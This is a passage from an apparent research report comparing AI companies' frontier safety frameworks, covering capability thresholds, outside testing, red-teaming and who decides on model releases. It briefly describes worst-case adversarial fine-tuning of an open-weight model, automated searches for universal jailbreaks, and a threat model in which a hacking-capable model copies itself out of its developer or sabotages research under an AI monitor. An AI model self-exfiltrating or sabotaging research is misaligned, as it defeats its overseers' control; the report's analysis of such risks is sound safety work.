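Two frameworks can set the same threshold but differ greatly in strictness if they require different levels of proof that a model has crossed it. With Astra, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Amazon promises to apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed one. If tests left a 30% chance that a model had crossed the threshold, a company following OpenAI's approach would respond, while one following Amazon's wording could wait.

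Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Microsoft rates each ability as low, medium, high or critical, using descriptions instead of numbers because it wants flexibility while methods are still developing. But a reviewer under pressure to approve a launch will find it easier to argue about whether a model's help is "meaningful" than about whether a score is above 50.

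### Scenarios, scores and customers' uses

Meta began with outcomes it considered catastrophic and wrote scenarios that could lead to them. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In the first scenario for this outcome, small groups of these people gain enough knowledge and practical ability to carry out complex laboratory work. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. The high and moderate risk levels depend on how much the model helps someone towards a scenario.

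Meta's approach differs less from a threshold on abilities than it seems to. Google DeepMind also works backwards from harm, and Meta's scenarios still describe what people could do with a model's help. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. Meta's approach is distinctive for the word "uniquely", which matters a great deal when other companies have already released similar models.

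xAI and Magic put much more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most of the others. xAI's framework covers the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", so even a precise number need not bind the company. Magic called its capability levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

Outsiders can check a score, and executives can't easily reinterpret it. But it is based on only a sample of the model's behavior. Suppose a company will release a model only if it answers fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, and tests it on 200 of them. A model that would answer 7% of all such questions still has about a one in ten chance of passing. A larger test would reduce this error but would not help if the testers had used the model badly. This is a particular concern at xAI and Magic, where a low score might mean only that the testers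 made little effort. METR found no commitment in either company's framework to draw out a model's full abilities.

NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. The same model could therefore be a minor risk when it summarizes documents and a serious one when it runs a company's network. Cohere mostly lists harms that models can already cause, such as writing insecure code or producing discriminatory results. The lack of a capability threshold is sensible for these harms, since a bank that uses a biased model to assess loans has a problem whether or not the model is near the frontier. But without thresholds, staff have no agreed point at which a more capable model needs a different kind of protection.

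### Four thresholds for help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best subject for a direct comparison because nearly every framework covers them. The table gives the lowest threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set, and one of the scenarios for Meta's least severe outcome. The wording for Google DeepMind and Meta comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

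| Company | Key words | Whom the model helps | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | For example, people with an undergraduate science degree | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "uplift in reference scenarios" | People with low to medium resources | The same scenarios without generative AI |
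| Meta | "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols" | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Whether the model "uniquely" enables it |

The four companies' thresholds describe roughly the same person, someone with limited training who could not make such a weapon alone. They differ more on how severe the harm must be. OpenAI's threshold covers any known biological or chemical threat, while Anthropic's requires weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google DeepMind asks whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", which comes closest to the calculation of probability and severity that a stated risk tolerance would require. Magic's threshold seems to be the highest, because it is met only if a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help.

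The choice of comparison may matter even more. In the invented example at the start of this subject, each would-be attacker had a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI, and the threshold was a rise of one in 5,000. Suppose that models already on the market have raised the chance to one in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to one in 900. The rise is more than five times the threshold when measured against the tools of 2021, but only one in 9,000, which is below the threshold, when measured against what is already available. A second release that added the same amount would also pass, although the two together would exceed the threshold.

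Meta's use of the word "uniquely" appears to allow comparisons with competitors' models. One argument for this is that holding back a model does little good if attackers can use a competitor's. But if every company reasons this way, the danger can keep growing without any company crossing its own threshold. Anthropic also allows comparisons with competitors when it decides whether to proceed, but it promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant.

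Level names are a poor guide to strictness. Microsoft classes helping a low-skilled person make a known weapon as "critical", while OpenAI classes helping a novice do so as only "High". A researcher who coded "has a critical threshold" as a sign of caution would be comparing thresholds that refer to different capabilities.

The companies also differ in what they promise to do. For models with High ability, OpenAI requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse before outside release. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, which include filters, access controls, red-teaming and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Its recommendation for the whole industry is more ambitious: developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

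The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is wider for novel weapons, where the danger is greater, than for known ones. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons. It makes no such prediction for its next threshold, which a model crosses when it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to design a novel weapon. For that threshold, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses and to advise policymakers.

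### When AI speeds up AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research are the hardest to define, and they are the ones Anthropic may already have reached. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

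Doubling the speed means achieving two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so one year at double speed would have to produce the same. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

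OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's on one measure, speed. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeping this up for several months, or by being a superhuman AI research scientist. A company whose research ran at three times its normal speed could be well past Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test. But OpenAI's plan is to halt development once a model reaches its threshold, until the company has specified sufficient safeguards, whereas Anthropic's plan contains no automatic halt. It therefore makes little sense to ask which company's rule is stricter overall.

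Anthropic has had trouble measuring this ability. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a new definition that month, then changed it in April and again in July. The July version clarified that AI does not cross the threshold by merely preventing a slowdown. For example, if progress would fall to half its usual speed without AI tools, tools that kept it at its usual speed would not cross the threshold, even though researchers would be moving twice as fast as they would without them.

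METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article credited partly to a bot, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. With a ninefold baseline, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a speedup of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to be confident about such a small difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

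On November 10, according to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document about its Mythos 5.2 model, dated the day before, had put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers both observed progress and progress the company expects. It is good that the rule counts expected progress, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time test results show it. But this makes the decision harder to check, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to do so.

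If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's plan calls for the company to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models for misalignment, and improve its red-teaming until its own staff find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will also report on this work, with review by at least one outside expert.

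Whether Anthropic must delay a model depends on its competitors. It promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such rivals have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Otherwise it would only "strongly consider" a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the policy now depends on facts about other companies that Anthropic will often be unable to establish. Anthropic's safety rule in effect gives weight to rivals' results, as firms' targets do in Cyert and March's model.

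### How well the traits fit the texts

Companies that sell to businesses do not tend to have narrower lists of risks. Microsoft and Amazon both cover CBRN weapons, hacking and automated AI research, while Meta, whose business is built on consumer apps, covers only two areas. Cohere sells to businesses and leaves out automated research and loss of control, but it is also small, and a developer that doesn't expect to build the most capable models has less reason to plan for those risks. Customers may influence which risks a company adds more than which it leaves out. NVIDIA and Cohere are the only two companies whose lists include discrimination, which is a legal problem for the businesses that buy from them. This is consistent with Pfeffer and Salancik's theory.

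A company's product mix, including whether it has a large consumer audience, is a poor predictor of whether its framework covers persuasion. Google DeepMind has a category for harmful manipulation, but so does NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips. Meta and xAI both have social networks and do not list it. OpenAI, which has one of the world's most popular chatbots, deals with persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

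A company that releases open weights should set thresholds that apply before release, since it can't filter requests or recall the model afterwards. Meta's framework is consistent with this, as it commits the company to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk. But OpenAI, whose best models are closed, also has thresholds that apply during development. NVIDIA releases open models and has conditions for halting development, yet METR found neither capability thresholds nor a testing schedule in its framework. Without a testing schedule, a company probably can't reliably stop in time.

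The evidence for research culture is somewhat better. Three of the four companies that began with AI research (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) have a category for misalignment or loss of control. The fourth, OpenAI, is borderline because it treats self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories. Among the other eight companies, only Magic, Microsoft and Naver have something similar. The conclusion depends on whether OpenAI counts. If it does, seven of the 12 companies have such a category, and the chance that all four research labs would be among them by luck is about 7%. If it does not, six companies have one, and the chance that at least three of the labs would be among them by luck is about 27%. Meta also weakens the case because it has a long-established research laboratory but no such category.

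Anthropic and OpenAI share most of the five traits, but their central documents set thresholds for different dangers. OpenAI has thresholds for hacking but not misalignment, while Anthropic has them for misalignment but not hacking. Anthropic deals with some risks under other policies, so the lack of a hacking threshold doesn't mean it ignores hacking. Still, all of these explanations would lead us to expect the two companies' thresholds to be more alike.

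The law may reduce these differences. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. California requires large developers to describe any thresholds they use to identify catastrophic abilities, but lets them choose the thresholds. The Code should therefore make companies' thresholds more like OpenAI's and less like Microsoft's, which are purely descriptive.

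Companies can also satisfy the law in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The company notes there that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal computing thresholds. Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately when they differ from its policy. Researchers can learn more about how a company's traits shape its risk process from its voluntary document, because compliance documents will tend to be similar whichever company writes them.

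### Companies without a published framework

By December 2025, eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments had not published a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai. Neither had DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not made the commitments. Any of the four may have internal thresholds, but outsiders can't compare them or tell whether a release has crossed them.

One explanation for the three Chinese companies is that they answer to the state, so a voluntary document would add little. The Future of Life Institute's view that Chinese regulation largely accounts for their safety scores gives this some support. If so, their thresholds should be similar regardless of company size or funding, because the same authorities would set the requirements for all of them. But Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments while subject to Chinese rules, so it evidently did not see the two as alternatives at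 the time. American companies now have legal duties too, and they still publish their own frameworks.

Mistral has not publicly defined measurable levels of risk. State rules in China cannot explain this, because Mistral is French. Its models trail the best ones, but that cannot explain it either, because Cohere, Naver and G42 are in a similar position and have all published something. Mistral signed the EU Code, which commits it to defining measurable levels of risk for any model covered by the Code's safety chapter, so it may have to define them privately.

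All four companies release many or most of their models as open weights. A comparison limited to published frameworks leaves them out, so its findings about open weights depend mainly on Meta and NVIDIA, two very rich companies that could afford to write a framework whether or not they released open weights.

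## How companies test models and decide on release

A threshold matters only if testers can tell that a model has crossed it and someone then acts on their findings. Companies publish less about these steps than about the thresholds. The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2026 index, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Because the companies described their own conduct and several left questions blank, the survey is better evidence of how their arrangements differ than of how well they work.

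### Outside testers and their terms

The table combines the survey answers with what the institute found in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its tests. "UK AISI" and "US CAISI" are the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | GLM-5 |
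| Outside testers before release | UK AISI, US CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | UK AISI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and three others | None |
| Deepest access | Version without refusals or filters | Unreleased versions, with reasoning visible | Filters switched off | Version without refusals or filters | – |
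| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated | – |
| Finished before broad internal use | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | – |
| Publication | Testers need approval to publish pre-release results | Testers may publish after company review | Company publishes its own summary | Not stated | – |

The difference in access affects what a test can show. A company can switch off the filters around a model, but the model has still been trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI and Meta gave at least one tester a "helpful-only" version, which lacks both the filters and this training. Google DeepMind reported only that it switched off the filters. If Gemini then refused to explain a step in making a pathogen, testers would have to work out whether it could have explained the step without the refusal training.

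OpenAI used a wide range of testers, which helped it rank first for risk assessment in the index. However, the survey asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, and only the two government institutes met that definition for GPT-5.5. METR was the only other organization OpenAI listed as having no financial ties, but it did not test the model directly because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

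OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that what they pay testers never depends on the results. But a testing firm that wants another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Working unpaid creates a different problem, because a nonprofit like METR then has to find the money and staff for each test. Meta's list includes a more obvious conflict of interest, since Scale AI tested how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests and Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.

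A survey about each company's best publicly available model can make a company look less careful because it has withheld its most dangerous model from general release. Anthropic received the highest overall grade but named only the British institute for Opus 4.7. That model was weaker than Mythos, which Anthropic had already restricted, on the biology and hacking tests that compared the two.

None of the five companies said it had promised to reproduce an outside tester's report in full. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model once the model is public, but OpenAI decides what its system card includes from their earlier work. When METR published findings from an earlier pre-release test, it wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. This is reassuring about that report, but readers can't tell how often a company's right of review discourages testers from writing one.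 The government institutes that test models also prefer to keep certain findings private.

Outsiders also rarely check the tests that companies run themselves. For the nine models in the index, the institute found no mention of independent experts verifying a developer's own tests for dangerous abilities. Illinois has mandated yearly audits starting in 2028, with full access for the auditor and a published report. But the audits will check whether a company follows its framework, so a company that faithfully carries out a weak test could still pass.

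After release, companies pay members of the public to find weaknesses, on differing terms. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new general method of defeating its biological safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar discovery in GPT-5.5. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google lets people who find flaws choose when to publish, giving them more freedom than its pre-release testers have. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security flaws but excludes problems with how its models behave.

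### Shorter tests and missing trials

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, under pressure to stay ahead of competitors. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. For GPT-5.5, released a year later, OpenAI said in its survey answer that the longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a dangerous ability takes one team 30 days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. The chance of finding it in time is then

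1 − e^(−days/30).

One team's chance of success is about 10% after three days, 45% after 18 days and more than 99% after six months. Adding testers can partly make up for a shorter testing period. If three teams search independently for 18 days, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real teams tend to try the same things first. Some laboratory experiments also take just as long with more teams.

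Human uplift trials, which compare how far people get with and without a model's help, are among the slowest tests but come closest to measuring what most thresholds describe. The institute found none in the nine developers' latest system cards. Anthropic ran two for Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized trial in its system cards since GPT-5. Google DeepMind could cite a laboratory trial with novices that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund, but the newest Gemini model in it was 2.5 Pro.

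One explanation is competition, because a trial that takes months will often finish after the next model is ready. Another is that the result might no longer change the decision. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.5 as dangerous enough to need strong biological safeguards, so proof that it helps novices would lead to the same safeguards. This second explanation is reasonable for a model near a threshold the company already assumes it has crossed, but the company still needs to know how large the danger is to judge how much protection is enough.

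OpenAI cites its frequent releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests. It runs these tests on every model its framework covers, and adds slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, when its reviewers want more evidence. For GPT-5.6, it also used more than 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Such a search will miss any kind of failure that nobody has set up the software to look for. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1 million, which is a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up.

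Less frequent testing can reflect an effort to test more thoroughly rather than lower standards. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, but a model can now improve for longer between rounds.

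### Testing before staff use the model

OpenAI finished its outside tests of GPT-5.5 after many of its teams had begun to use the model, while Meta finished its tests of Muse Spark before widespread internal use. The order matters because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI wrote in the survey that a model with strong hacking skills could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research if it had a tendency to do so. OpenAI's main protection was another AI model that monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

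The institute urged OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI has since proposed doing some of the review even earlier. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Intervening at these stages is better than waiting for a launch meeting, but OpenAI was still writing the rules that would make the September proposal binding.

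### Why OpenAI trained one model to be dangerous

The clearest evidence that tests depend on the product comes from two OpenAI models released under the same version of the company's framework. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, released in August 2025, but OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, private.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers, before releasing gpt-oss, tried to make it as dangerous as they could by retraining it as an attacker might. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. According to OpenAI,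 its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI did none of this for GPT-5.5. It said in the survey that testing a helpful-only version was enough for a model whose weights it does not release. Its framework makes the same distinction, giving fine-tuning as an example of a test for models whose weights will become public. OpenAI's product plans may have influenced this rule, since it published the rule in April 2025, two weeks after announcing that it would release an open-weight model.

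The distinction makes sense because users can undo the safeguards built into an open model. The *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed attempts to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge. A High rating would therefore have been a much bigger problem for gpt-oss than for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI could release with filters and monitoring despite its High rating.

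In the invented example of 50 would-be attackers, the same model could pass review with closed weights and fail with open weights. The company there accepted no more than 0.01 extra attacks a year. Suppose a helpful-only test suggests that a new model raises each attacker's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, while retraining raises it to one in 1,000. With closed weights and filters that stop nine in ten harmful uses, the expected number of extra attacks is 50 × (0.0005 − 0.00001) × 0.1, or about 0.002, well within the limit. With open weights, attackers can retrain the model and remove the filters, so the expected number is about 0.05, as in the original example, or five times the limit.

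OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine its method. METR (2025) focused on whether OpenAI's approach could show that retraining would bring gpt-oss to High, and did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back later.

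Keeping weights private only partly justifies the lighter test. A thief could retrain GPT-5.5 from stolen weights just as they could retrain gpt-oss, and OpenAI would not know what the resulting model could do. The company is relying on its security to prevent theft. A sensible compromise would be to retrain a closed model occasionally, perhaps once a generation, to find out how much a thief would gain.

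Releasing open weights also does not lead every company to run such tests. The institute found no mention of tests for dangerous biological or hacking abilities in the material on DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Mistral's latest models. OpenAI already had the staff, test equipment and review panel when it decided to release open weights. The release changed what the staff tested, but it would not have led OpenAI to put these resources in place.

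### Red-teaming a hundred products

Microsoft has a different problem because it puts AI into a great many products and often uses other developers' models. Bullwinkel and colleagues at the company describe its approach in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, then look for ways it could cause harm there.

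Most of the problems they describe are unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. In one case, an outdated video-processing component in an AI application gave attackers a way to reach internal systems. In others, the team examined how a chatbot responded to people in distress and whether an image generator drew bosses as men and secretaries as women. Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones.

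This kind of red-teaming finds problems that a test of the model alone would miss. A model that is harmless in a chat window may leak confidential files once a customer connects it to a company's email. But Microsoft's testers could check a hundred products this way and learn little about whether the underlying model helps someone make a pathogen. A company that sells another developer's model has to test for that separately or trust the developer's tests. Counting red-team exercises would make Microsoft look far more thorough than Anthropic, though the two companies are largely looking for different things.

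Early customers also do a kind of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. By comparison, OpenAI named seven outside organizations in the survey that tested the model or its safeguards. The partners used the model for real work, so they were more likely to notice errors in a spreadsheet than a dangerous ability.

### Meta hands routine reviews to software

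Meta changes its apps so often that reviewing each change by hand is expensive. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a change to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements.

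Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which suggests a wider scope. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favorable and thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people still checked it.

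Both are probably right, and which effect is larger depends on what the questionnaire misses. Suppose Meta makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 100 carry a serious risk, and the system sends 90 of those to a human reviewer and approves the other ten automatically. If auditors then examine a random 5% of the automated decisions, they will see, on average, one of these risky changes every two years. Such audits can measure the error rate over time, but they cannot replace a review that stops a particular launch.

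The biggest change is in who decides whether a human review is needed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can ask for a deeper study. At Meta, product teams now decide in most cases whether to request a manual review, and Meta judges these teams partly on how fast they launch. Allyn and Bond also attribute the change to growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others, so Meta's size is not the only cause.

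Because the law limited what Meta could do, decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with its headquarters in Ireland. Meta therefore uses different review processes for its European and American users, although the company's owner, budget and culture are the same. These reviews mostly concern app features rather than the release of frontier models, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta reviewed Muse Spark.

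### Who decides, and who can stop a release

The table shows how each company goes from testing a model to deciding whether to release it. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon come from the frameworks they published in February 2025. Anthropic's first two entries describe the policy it had until February 2026.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who else has a formal check |
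|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's safety committee can delay a launch |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | The same two people | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision; the trust can now order an outside review |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of three councils | Councils approve the response plan; the final say on release is unclear | None identified |
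| Meta | An internal governance function | Not clear; the Chief AI Officer receives reports of rule-breaking | None identified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | None identified |
| Amazon | The team that tests the model | Senior leadership | None identified |

OpenAI has the longest written process for deciding on release. Staff compile the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend different conditions. OpenAI wants its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and its leadership can reject them. The institute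 thinks OpenAI should remove this power.

The group also considers what competitors have released. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the competitor. The last condition requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

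The first version of OpenAI's framework, in December 2023, let leadership decide on releases and gave the board the right to reverse those decisions, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. In September 2024, the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, wrote that the committee could delay launches over safety concerns. Its four initial members were a machine-learning professor, the head of a technology company, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

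It is hard to know how much the committee uses this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release. The committee also depends on OpenAI's leadership to brief it on the safety tests for major models. The staff work behind those briefings may have changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

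At Anthropic, the policy in force until February 2026 required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged the case together, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 the company gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His position made him harder to ignore than a junior compliance manager, but he also had a large personal stake in the company's success.

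Anthropic strengthened the outside check in April 2026. The trust can now request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewer, and management has to brief it regularly. The trust now has a better way to get independent information than OpenAI's committee does, although the committee still has more direct power over releases.

The other four companies say less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the full version of SaferAI's assessment, found that frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. For example, Google DeepMind's framework refers the response to a dangerous model to bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council, but doesn't explain which would prevail if they disagreed.

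Meta told the institute that reports of breaches of its framework will go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. This answer was about whistleblowing and doesn't establish who approves a release. Meta created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 for the head of its new AI lab, so complaints about a model may reach the person in charge of building it.

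Microsoft asks its executive officers to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Amazon's testers report any model that crosses a threshold to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before release. At both companies, executives can stop a release, but the frameworks give nobody outside management the power to overrule them. Their boards could presumably intervene, but, like SpaceX's board, they have many other businesses to oversee.

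Governments have recently stopped releases more visibly than any company board has. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of launch, citing national security, according to the institute. Anthropic restored it on July 1. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. When a release depends on such a request, the developer's form of governance explains little about the timing.

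### How far the traits explain testing and review

Product mix is the trait that best explains how companies test models and decide on release. OpenAI applied the same framework to both of its models, with mostly the same people, so its culture is unlikely to explain why it retrained only one of them. The case also supports the prediction drawn from Perrow that irreversible releases get the strictest review, at least within a company that already tests seriously. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have no similar tests, so product mix affects testing only in combination with something else, probably money or a concern about catastrophic risk.

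More funding seems to pay for more tests but not longer ones. OpenAI can pay for several outside firms and a very large automated search, but it and Google DeepMind, which has a much richer parent, both reported two to three weeks of access. This is very weak evidence against Cyert and March's prediction that spare money lengthens tests, because it comes from only two companies in one broad survey category. The reported cut in OpenAI's testing time fits their other prediction, that pressure from rivals shortens tests.

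Size has a more complicated effect than the theories suggested. Meta's reviews became more standardized, as the Aston studies would predict, but the company did this by giving specialists less to do. Large companies also do not always put more steps between testers and decision makers. Amazon's framework sends test results straight to senior leaders, whereas OpenAI's adds an advisory group between them. Reporting could still take more steps in practice than on paper if a tester has to persuade several managers that a threshold has been crossed before anyone writes the report.

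A company's governance form mainly affects the release decision. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two public benefit corporations, give a named body outside management a specific role in reviewing a model's risks. OpenAI's safety committee and framework are both older than its new legal form, though, so the nonprofit's control probably explains the committee better than that form does. Governance form does not seem to determine how companies test. Meta, an ordinary public company, finished its outside tests before broad internal use, while OpenAI did not.

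Research culture has the weakest support as a predictor. La Porte's and Weick's work suggested that safety-minded labs would let testers halt a release, but none of these companies gives individual testers that power in its published procedures. Anthropic comes closest with its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a senior executive. A respected researcher may be able to stop a launch by objecting loudly enough, but written procedures would not show this.

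## What happens when one company changes

Companies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell by comparing them which trait shaped their risk processes. Following one company through a change avoids much of this problem because its founders and early history stay the same. If OpenAI's risk process changed when its legal form did, its origins as a research lab could not explain the change.

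Other things change at the same time, though. Models improve, laws take effect and competitors release products. Researchers therefore compare the company with others that did not go through the same change, as Hausman did with nuclear reactors:

effect = change at the company − average change at the comparison companies

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed the whole industry equally. It assumes that the company would otherwise have followed the same path as its rivals, which is doubtful for AI developers. They react to one another, so one company's change always affects its rivals to some degree. Managers also plan a restructuring or stock-market listing long in advance, so a company may change its rules before the official date. With only four companies, the one that changed its structure would have a 25% chance of moving furthest even if the new structure had no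 effect.

The table sets out four cases.

| Company | Organizational change | Change in risk process | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Completed its restructuring in October 2025 | Loosened parts of its framework in April 2025 | More competitors; reports of shorter safety tests |
| xAI | Gave up benefit-corporation status in May 2024; joined SpaceX in February 2026 | Removed its numerical thresholds in June 2026 | SpaceX's listing; purchase of a coding company; European rules |
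| Meta | Formed a new AI unit in 2025 and moved away from releasing its best models openly | Replaced its framework in April 2026 | California's law took effect |
| Anthropic | Grew more than fivefold between late 2024 and September 2026; went public in November 2026 | Rewrote its policy in February 2026 | Little federal interest in safety rules |

### OpenAI loosened its rules before it restructured

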